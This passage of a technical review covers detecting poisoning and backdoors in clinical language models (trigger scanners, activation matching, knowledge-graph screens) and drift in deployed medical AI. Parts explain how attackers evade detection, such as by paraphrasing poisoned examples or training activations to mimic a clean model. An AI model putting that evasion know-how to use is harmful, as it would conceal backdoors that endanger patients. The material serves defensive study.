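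Agreement between models can be misleading too, because developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of being learned by any one model. If the models' training data were independent, three models would all learn it about once in 8,000 times (0.05³). If all three developers used the same crawl and kept the same pages, it would happen once in 20. Copilot and Gemini both described the invented disease bixonimania as real, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. PMC-Llama was even fine-tuned from Llama's weights, so comparing those two could miss any error PMC-Llama inherited.

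Prepared questions are also unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Comparing the model with an unrelated one on real charts is more likely to expose the backdoor, because the unrelated model should not respond to the trigger and would give a different answer. But the hospital then has to pay for two models and may have to send patient data to a second vendor.

Asking another model to judge a single answer is not a reliable way to check for poisoning. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the figure presumably means that GPT-4 caught fewer than 1% of the malicious answers. These answers included plausible medical reasons, which probably made them harder to spot.

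### Rewording the question

An attack may depend on particular wording, so an answer that changes when the tester rewords the question is a possible warning sign. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase the prompts for their attacked models. The table shows the average change in attack success rate, apparently in percentage points.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions added to the prompt | −33.4 | −5.7 |
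| Poisoned fine-tuning | −42.7 | −16.9 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning that included paraphrases | −10.5 | +1.1 |

Paraphrasing weakened the attacks on GPT-4o much more than those on Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases. The bottom row is more worrying because it shows that an attacker with little more than a second language model can largely defeat the test by varying the wording of the poisoned examples.

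These figures also measure how much paraphrasing weakens an attack, not how well it detects one. A poisoned Llama that prescribes the dangerous drug combination under both wordings passes the test because its answers are consistent. Clean models sometimes fail because they too change their answers when users rephrase a question. A tester should therefore put the same pairs of questions to another model and look for a topic on which the suspect model's answers change unusually often.

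### Examining the weights

A tester who has the model file can look for traces of poisoning in the weights. Yang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3 70B, which they had fine-tuned using LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. They compared the largest absolute values in the weight matrices of adapters trained on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned. These values tended to be larger when more of the data was poisoned.

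Weight size isn't yet a usable test because, as Yang and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether one model's weights are unusually large without a baseline. The best baseline would be an adapter trained on clean data for the same task, but a hospital that had one could just compare the two models' answers. Large weights may also reflect how much training changed the model, whether or not the change was harmful. GPT-4 wrote the clean answers in this experiment, and they were probably close to what Llama would have written anyway, so training on them may have changed it little. Fine-tuning on clean data for an unfamiliar task might produce the same large weights as poisoning.

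Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned model by shrinking the adapter's weights. For the attack that made the model order unnecessary X-rays, this cut the success rate from 100% to 72%, but it worked less well on attacks that were more effective to begin with. The formula replaces each weight x with x(1 − αe⁻ˣ), where α sets the strength of the change. They say that it shrinks larger values more, but as printed it shrinks large positive values less. With their settings, it would also change most small weights by less than 2%, so it is worth checking the code before trying the repair.

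### Scanning for triggers

Instead of judging the weights by their size, a scanner can use the model to reconstruct the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model file but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings. Poisoned models tend to reproduce memorised training examples, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger.
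2. Software looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. The scanner places each fragment before a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction. A trigger tends to have three effects: the model links the question only weakly to the fragment, its answer becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely.
4. The scanner tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more questions. It flags the model if any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount.

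The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

score = γ × attention from question to fragment + δ × unpredictability of the answer + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

The likelihood is on a logarithmic scale, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A low score is suspicious.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure computer code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left it out of the top ten.

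Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of the 41 models, all with the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, and downloaded the other two. They varied the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find one kind of backdoor in many models, but weaker evidence that it can find other kinds. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

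None of the backdoors involved medical advice, and the last step would have to change for a medical scan. The scanner detected the hostile sentence by measuring how similar the answers to different questions became, and it detected insecure code with a program that finds security flaws. A model that leaves out warnings about warfarin would still write a different answer for each patient, so the scanner would need a reliable way to recognise a missing warning. The scanner would find nothing in a model that had learned a false claim without a trigger.

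The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes scanning easier, but it also means lightly rewording a question may not disable a backdoor.

### Comparing internal activity

Some backdoors are triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. For example, one might respond to any elderly patient taking a blood thinner, however the doctor describes them. The Microsoft scanner depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for such leaks in a model with this type of trigger and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

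Their own method uses activations, the numbers that a model calculates at each layer as it processes text. They start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect normally works but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and give each prompt a score:

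score = sum over all layers of (1 − similarity between the two models' activations)

A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn.

In eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored on average between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Real auditors don't have those prompts, so the scores of related prompts matter more. The study used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on its own topic. One model's backdoor was triggered by people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. In that model, prompts about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 2.7 above. An auditor of a clinical model could organise the prompts by drug, disease and patient group, and check whether an unexpected topic scored near the top.

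The method used by Haselhorst and colleagues ranks topics by suspicion but does not establish that a model is poisoned. Some topic will rank first even in a clean model, so a person has to investigate whether the top-ranked topic reflects a real problem. The method is unlikely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary password, because such a password has no related topics. Each audit also requires training a new copy of the model. The models tested all had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

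The researchers also tested whether an attacker could evade the method by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that hiding the backdoor weakens it. But in one version, the relevant topic's rank fell from 1st to 31st out of 518 while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. Someone who wanted to harm patients might accept a less reliable backdoor if it were harder to detect.

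#### Detecting a backdoor in use

Activations might also reveal a backdoor while it is operating. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features. They found five features that changed in more than one of three backdoors in the same model, then tried suppressing these features in other backdoors. When the user mentioned a particular country, one of these other backdoors made the model give harmful advice, such as about a child who had swallowed a cleaning product. Suppressing a single feature reduced that backdoor's success by 81%.

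The team also trained a detector on a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores are promising for research but too low for a hospital where nearly every prompt is clean. The shared features mattered less when the attacker had edited the weights directly. Suppressing any one of them reduced that attack's success by at most 42%.

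A backdoor may be easy to detect but hard to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

Impressive figures in this field can also come from the design of the test. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a feature with 100% precision and 25% recall in a 360-million-parameter model. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the test catches. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them triggered, and the threshold always flagged the top 5%, or 125 prompts. As Kumar acknowledges, even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of the 500, or 25%. The feature did rank triggered prompts at the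 top, but the precision and recall figures would change with a different threshold.

### Screening answers against known facts

A hospital can also check what a model writes without knowing how the model was made. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relationships between them. They used BIOS, a graph that its creators extracted automatically from biomedical papers. After removing synonyms, the team had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships.

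Suppose the model writes that warfarin does not interact with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. GPT-4 first turns the sentence into a triplet of concept, relationship and concept (warfarin, does not interact with, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole). A smaller language model trained on PubMed searches then finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that different names for the same thing can still match. If there is an exact match, the screen ignores the approximate ones.

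Next, the software checks whether the graph contains the matched triplet. If it doesn't, the software flags the claim as potentially harmful. Negative claims need another step because the graph mostly records positive relationships. The matching tends to turn "does not interact with" into "interacts with", so the software detects the negation and reverses the result. If the model says two drugs don't interact but the graph records that they do, the software flags the claim.

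The screen had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3% on whole passages, giving an F1 score of 85.7%. Recall on individual claims was lower, at 81.3%, as expected if one suspicious claim is enough to flag a passage.

#### When harmful answers are rare

Precision depends on how many of the tested passages are harmful. The mix in this test follows from the published figures, including an accuracy of 78.1%. Let h be the share of passages that were harmful. The screen missed 8.1% of them, or 0.081h. For its precision to be 80.3%, its false alarms must have made up

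0.919h × (1 ÷ 0.803 − 1) = 0.2255h

of all passages. Together, these errors account for the 21.9% that the screen got wrong:

0.081h + 0.2255h = 0.219, so h ≈ 0.7146

About 71% of the test passages were harmful, so the false-alarm rate among the harmless ones was about 56% (0.2255 × 0.7146 ÷ 0.2854). Results for versions of the screen with a different graph or matching model imply almost the same share of harmful passages, which supports the calculation.

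With so many harmful passages, a screen that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 83%, only slightly below the actual 85.7%.

Alber and colleagues also give results for a version labelled "manual", probably because people, rather than GPT-4, picked out the claims. Its figures imply that half of the passages were harmful and that the false-alarm rate was 22%. The table applies both versions to 10,000 answers, 100 (1%) of which are harmful.

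| | Automatic version | "Manual" version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 92 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Harmless answers flagged | About 5,590 of 9,900 | About 2,170 of 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Clinicians using the automatic version would have to review more than half of all answers, and about 61 of every 62 alarms would be false, so they would soon learn to ignore the alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 56% to about 0.9%.

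#### Gaps in the graph

When Alber and colleagues tested the screen on claims taken from the graph itself, some of them scrambled to make them false, it was right 99.4% of the time. This suggests that matching claims to the graph isn't the main difficulty. Many errors probably arise when GPT-4 extracts claims from ordinary prose, or when a true claim is missing from the graph. A second graph, UMLS, had a serious gap of this kind, with no route from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Recall with UMLS was even higher, at 94.5%, but largely because the screen also rejected so many true claims.

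The screen can't catch a dangerous omission, such as a missing warfarin warning, because there is no claim to match. A triplet also has no obvious place for a dose, so the screen could approve the right drug at ten times the right dose.

An attacker might also poison the graph. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could use a language model to corrupt graphs built from medical papers. If so, the same false paper could corrupt both the model and the graph used to catch its errors.

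A narrower screen may be more practical. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases and adding layers of protection around high-risk content. A hospital could start with drug interactions, using a database that pharmacists already maintain, and flag only answers that contradict an entry or omit a serious warning. The screen would then no longer flag a claim just because it is missing from the database. The hospital would still need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own answers, most of which should be harmless.

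## Why performance changes after deployment

A clinical LLM can get worse without any attack. Its vendor may replace the model, the hospital may edit the prompt or the documents, or the patients and tasks may change. Medical guidance may change while the model's knowledge stays the same. Clinicians may start using the tool differently, and one AI system's output may become part of another's input. Researchers have tested some of these causes directly in LLMs, but the longest records come from older and simpler software.

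### Older prediction models

A clinical prediction model calculates a patient's risk of one event from a set of measurements. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) compared seven ways of building such models from the records of US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Some of the models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. The researchers trained these models on patients admitted in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012.

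The models' ability to rank patients by risk barely changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that, given one patient who developed the injury and one who did not, the models assigned the higher risk to the right patient about 75% of the time throughout. But they increasingly overestimated the risks. The share of patients who developed the injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the patients were older and more often had diabetes or cancer.

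A model can still rank patients correctly when its predicted risks are wrong, because ranking depends only on order. Suppose a model predicts risks of 20%, 10% and 5% for three patients whose true risks are now 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The order is still perfect, but every prediction is double the true risk. A hospital that orders extra blood tests for anyone above 8% will test the second patient unnecessarily. Statisticians use the term "calibration" for how well predicted risks match observed ones.

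EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model predicted 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred at the start of the period and 2.7 times as many by the end, though its ability to rank patients by risk did not steadily decline. The likely explanation is that surgeons took on riskier patients, which raised the predictions, while better care kept more of them alive.

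Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI degrades, classify such changes by what has moved. If X is the information the model receives and Y is the right answer, then:

- in covariate shift, P(X) changes, as when the patients get older
- in label shift, P(Y) changes, as when kidney injury becomes rarer
- in concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same patient now has a different right answer, as when a guideline is revised.

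Changes in how a hospital records data can matter more than changes in its patients. *Validation is not enough*, a July 2026 study of deployed clinical AI systems, found that missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which measurements were available were more closely associated with loss of calibration than patients' demographics or disease frequency were. These data changes often appeared before calibration worsened, but the association doesn't prove that they caused it.

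### When the vendor changes the model

An LLM uses the same weights for every task, so further training to improve one ability may damage another. Guan and colleagues call the loss of earlier knowledge catastrophic forgetting. For example, an update meant to make a model more cautious might lead it to answer the warfarin question with "ask your pharmacist" instead of naming the interaction.

The best-known evidence that updates change a model's behaviour comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The results look less alarming when one considers what each test measured.

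| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 | What seems to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% | Unclear |
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | The model stopped working through the steps |
| Computer code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% | The model added formatting marks around the code |
| The same code without the extra text | 52% | 70% | The code itself improved |
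| Giving a yes-or-no answer in the requested format | 99.5% | 0.5% | The model capitalised the first letter |
| Answering questions through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% | Partly, the program could now read the model's replies |

The drop in working code is mostly a grading artefact, although a hospital whose software expects an exact format would still have a problem. The prime-number result reflects a change in how the model follows instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points, but the June version did not follow the request and called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were composite, so its accuracy was about 50%.

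The medical result is harder to interpret. The score fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. If every change was to or from the correct option, 8.2% of answers became wrong and 4.0% became right. The model may have lost some knowledge, but in the example Chen and colleagues published, it again skipped the reasoning it was asked for. Some answers would also change on a second run of the same version. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5's answers differed 2.8% to 7.0% of the time between runs of the same version and 27% of the time between versions.

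Updates can also change a model's security. A well-known attack got direct answers to 78% of 100 sensitive questions from the March version and 31% from the June version. A hospital therefore can't rely on attack tests of an earlier version, even when it has reason to expect the new one to be more secure.

*ChatLog* (2023) found smaller changes in performance. It tested ChatGPT monthly and daily on 21 collections of language tasks, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it recorded as below 5%.

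#### Radiology exams

Radiologists ran some of the first repeated medical tests of language models, using practice questions from the American College of Radiology. In *Performance of GPT-4 on the American College of Radiology In-Training Examination*, GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when the exam was repeated after several months, according to Guan and colleagues. This shows that its answers were unstable, but not that they got worse, because a new answer may correct an error or replace one wrong answer with another.

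A later study gave four models 172 questions over three months. AuntMinnie's *LLMs decrease in accuracy over time on radiology exams* reports that GPT-4 had the highest average score, 76%. Hall (2024), in *New Study Examines Short-Term Consistency of Large Language Models in Radiology*, reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell by eight percent between the first month and the third, but does not specify whether this means percentage points. The drop is roughly 11 to 14 questions, depending on the interpretation. According to Health Imaging's *Experts highlight 'significant concerns' with fluctuating accuracy of popular large language models*, Claude improved by 3% over the same period, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard fluctuated, and the models changed fewer answers as the study went on. AuntMinnie's headline about declining accuracy therefore fits only GPT-4 well.

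In some repeated tests, performance improved or stayed the same. *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance* reports that GPT-4 scored 58.5% on a set of 106 radiology questions and its successor, GPT-4o, scored 69.8% on the same set. In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 analysis of cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports*, GPT-4 checked written heart scan reports for signs of inflammation, and a retest in July and August 2023 gave identical results. However, the interval between tests was short, and the vendor may not have changed the model in that time.

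#### Medical replications from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover longer periods. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, tested GPT-4 on 191 questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with answer options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them.

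The paper reports that the larger improvement was statistically insignificant, with a p-value of 1.00, but this can't be right. The model answered 130 questions correctly in the first round and 156 in the second. Even in the case least favourable to significance, 61 answers would have improved and 35 would have got worse, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because the questions were public throughout and GPT-4 could browse the web, so it may have learned or looked up some of the answers.

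*Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 on bowel disease guidelines three times over 180 days. Its true-or-false score rose from 47 to 50 out of 51, while its multiple-choice score fell from 46 to 43 out of 51. Between day 15 and day 180, seven multiple-choice answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model's ability changed.

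The most informative replication used real conversations instead of exam questions. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on transcripts of calls to patients in a Chinese heart trial. For each call, GPT-4 had to identify who was speaking and decide whether the patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication. Trained staff had already judged the same calls. The table shows GPT-4's results on 321 calls from one hospital.

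| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with staff | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| True "yes" cases identified | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| True "no" cases identified | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

The model's overall figures were similar in 2023 and 2025, but the share of "yes" cases it missed rose from 3.9% to 8.3%, and it raised far fewer false alarms. This looks more like a shift towards answering "no" than a decline in the model's ability to tell the cases apart, but the extra missed cases matter if staff rely on the tool to find patients who have been in hospital. The January 2024 result is more likely to reflect a real decline, because both kinds of error increased.

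### When the hospital changes prompts, templates or documents

Suppose a hospital redesigns its admission form and moves allergies from the medication list to a new page. An assistant instructed to summarise the medication list will stop mentioning allergies, even though the model and the patients are the same. Duke limited its assistant to two years of notes, which could similarly cause it to omit older diagnoses.

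There is strong evidence that prompts affect answers, but most of it comes from experiments rather than from hospitals that tracked their own prompt edits. The size of the effect also varies. Shi and colleagues tried three prompts on all 1,046 calls in their study, and GPT-4's agreement with staff ranged from 86.0% to 87.6%, a smaller difference than the four-point change between two dates with the same prompt. In the DAS study, adding one sentence about multiple correct options lowered some models' scores by more than 35%.

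An update can also change how well a prompt works. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped it a great deal in March 2023 but had no effect in June. A hospital may spend weeks refining a prompt for one version and find that the next version needs a different one.

### When patients and tasks change

During the first wave of COVID-19, hospitals' sepsis alerts, which came from prediction models, began to behave differently because the patients and their care had changed. One hospital temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A comparable change for an LLM would be extending a summarising tool from short surgical stays to intensive care, where charts are much longer and an important detail is easier to miss.

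Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their own model on follow-up calls, and it agreed with staff 94.7% of the time at one hospital and 92.3% at another, where the typical transcript was less than half as long. The difference is small, but the training data included calls from both hospitals, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar groups of patients.

### When medical guidance changes

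A model with fixed weights can become wrong when medical evidence changes, even if its answers stay the same. In 2011, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence from medical trials, found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, the updated review concluded that they may help, though the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against antibiotic resistance. A model that learned the 2011 conclusion would now give outdated advice.

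In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from changes in the verdicts of Cochrane reviews. They collected reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 and found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of them. They gave eight models only the question and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

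This may not reflect heavy reliance on old knowledge, because random guessing among three options would give the outdated verdict 33% of the time. A model that always answered "insufficient" would do so 46% of the time, because that was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions. The models' F1 scores on the latest verdicts were 26% to 35%, about the same as guessing would produce, and two models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the latest verdicts better than the old ones. A fairer measure would be whether a model that gets the current verdict wrong picks the outdated one more often than the remaining option, after adjusting for how often it chooses each label overall.

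Vladika and colleagues have better evidence in their full set of 16,501 questions. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. All the models had training data up to 2023, so the cutoff date can't explain a drop that began years earlier. The researchers then searched OLMo 2's public training data for each review's title and found that older reviews generally appeared more often. Text reporting a new finding may be in the training data but outnumbered by years of text repeating the old one.

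*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found the same pattern with clinical guidelines. Every model it tested did worse on more recent recommendations, and again the cutoff date did not fully explain the decline.

#### Giving the model the new guideline

Retrieval seems the obvious remedy because a hospital can update its library without retraining the model. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations, such as new doses, thresholds or groups of eligible patients. For each change, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for the current advice. GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included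 everything important in the revision.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (best) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The middle column matters more for patients than the gap between the first and last columns, which Zeng and colleagues emphasise. A minor omission can keep an answer from fully applying a change, and longer recommendations were harder to apply in full. Even so, the best model gave clinically incorrect advice 8.4% of the time when given the new evidence. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones to be clinically wrong.

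Qwen3-4B repeated old advice most often when a revision adjusted an existing recommendation. Outdated content appeared in 10.7% of its answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was new. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share of changes it fully applied. The researchers always supplied the old recommendation along with the new evidence, so a hospital might do better by removing superseded guidelines from its library. It could check this by running the same questions with and without them.

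The hospital also has to update its answer key. If it retests using the 2011 conclusion about antibiotics, an outdated model will still get a perfect score, while an updated model will lose marks for correct answers.

### When clinicians and their notes change

A doctor who starts using an assistant may check every citation at first, then stop after a few months without finding an error. The model makes the same mistakes as before, but more of them reach patients. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn of over-reliance and of clinicians losing skills they no longer practise, but give no measurements of either.

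Users can also change the answers by asking different questions. In the audit of advice about binge-eating disorder, models recommended the approved drug to patients far more often when the question was specifically about medication. If users learned to ask more specific questions, the tool would appear to improve.

A prediction model can appear less accurate when doctors act on its correct warnings. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors treat high-risk patients effectively, some of the predicted events never happen. A model that predicts kidney injury would therefore seem to overestimate risk if it helped doctors prevent injuries, and retraining it on the new records could make it rate similar patients as low risk.

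AI-written notes could create another loop. Suppose a drafting tool leaves out a penicillin allergy and a busy doctor signs the note. The next day, a summarising tool lists no allergies based on that note, and its summary goes into the chart, where it seems to confirm the note. If the hospital later fine-tunes a model on its notes, the omission also enters the training data. Most US hospitals that use generative AI already use it to draft notes.

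The closest evidence is a simulation described in ACP Internist. Researchers used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions to simulate hospitals adopting models that predict death or kidney injury. They found that such models may impair their own performance and that of other models. The simulation concerned numerical predictions, so it makes the loop plausible for notes but does not show how often the loop would harm anyone.

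### Is decline inevitable?

Guan and colleagues treat declining performance as a common problem across medical AI, including LLMs, and they offer substantial evidence on prediction models. In one study they cite, of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, models that predicted deaths stayed useful for more than a year after training and then gradually declined.

Kellogg and colleagues argue against assuming that general-purpose LLMs decline in the same way. A sepsis model learns from one hospital's patients, so it fits them best when training ends and less well as the patient population changes. A general LLM never learned a particular clinical task in a particular population, so it has no such fit to lose. The disagreement is narrower than it first seems, because they still expect an LLM's performance to vary with prompts, ageing knowledge and the setting where people use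 it.

The repeated tests support Kellogg and colleagues on one point, that steady decline is a poor description of an LLM that its vendor keeps updating. GPT-4's scores fell on US licensing questions, rose on UK ones, and fell and then recovered on the heart trial's calls. Guan and colleagues cite changed answers on the radiology exam and the results from Chen and colleagues as signs of degradation, but the changed answers don't show whether performance improved or worsened, and Chen and colleagues' results mix lost accuracy with changes in formatting.

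These tests can't settle the central argument, however, because they reused the same questions and so measured the effects of the vendor's changes to the model. Kellogg and colleagues' claim is about what happens when the patients change. Testing it would require running a model with fixed weights on new patients over several years, with clinicians judging the answers by each year's standards.

Their argument is also weaker for models that a hospital or vendor has fine-tuned, because a model trained on one hospital's notes fits that hospital's patients and habits, much as a sepsis model does. Kellogg and colleagues recognise a similar risk when staff adapt prompts and workflows too closely to present conditions. *Validation is not enough* also suggests that how data are recorded matters more than demographics. If so, an LLM that isn't fitted to a particular population is protected only from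 the smaller problem of demographic change.

Outdated knowledge is the strongest reason to expect performance to decline. If nobody updates a model or its documents, its advice will fall further behind current guidance, whatever data it was trained on. The decline may be slow, since over more than two decades the verdict changed for about a third of the questions that Cochrane revisited, but the pace will differ greatly between specialties. A hospital running a fixed open model should expect this gradual decline, while one that rents a model should also expect sudden improvements or declines, including some that the vendor never announces.

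## Detecting a fall in performance in a running system

Few medical AI tools come with a plan for noticing when they get worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) examined 49 research papers on medical LLM agents (systems that plan and use tools) and found that about 98% had no way to detect and correct drift. Research prototypes probably need this less, but hospitals can't assume that a product based on them will include it.

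A hospital can build a monitoring plan in five steps: record what is running, rerun a fixed set of cases, track inputs and outputs, grade a random sample of real answers, and set limits that trigger an alarm. The early steps take little time or effort but reveal little about patient care. Grading measures care more directly, but it takes clinicians' time.

### Recording versions and settings

The record should include the model's full name and date, the system prompt, the search settings and the version of the document library. If answers get worse in March, staff can see what changed that month. Such a record would show Duke's switch to a two-year search window, for instance.

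A vendor can change a rented model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or server software without changing its name, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. If a hospital had recorded only the model's name, its records would not have shown either change.

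OpenAI also returns a code with some responses and says the code identifies the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. The codes also varied for dated names, which customers choose because they expect a fixed model. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

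A new code may reflect only a move to another server, with no change in the model's answers. A hospital that investigated every new code would be investigating constantly, so it has to examine the model's output to find the changes that matter.

### Detecting silent changes by the vendor

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to check for changes. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat. Identical requests give slightly different probabilities, partly because of other traffic on the server, so the researchers compare averages from two periods:

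S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

They then mix the two sets of responses, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the original. If this rarely happens, the model or something around it has probably changed.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The new method had an AUROC of 0.915, versus 0.878 for a test that compared answers to 100 algebra questions. The error ranges overlap, so the new method isn't clearly the better detector, but hourly checks with it would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $332.

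They also checked 189 live services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open models, which customers might expect to stay the same. No vendor confirmed a change. Two of the companies they contacted did not reply and two would not give details, although one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

The rule for reporting a change required S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Hourly testing needs a strict rule, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 88 false alarms a year. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore aims to minimise false alarms, missed changes and cost together.

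Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ristea and Mavroudis later collected 129 different codes for that version. The studies cover different months, but the contrast suggests that most changes of code have little effect on the output.

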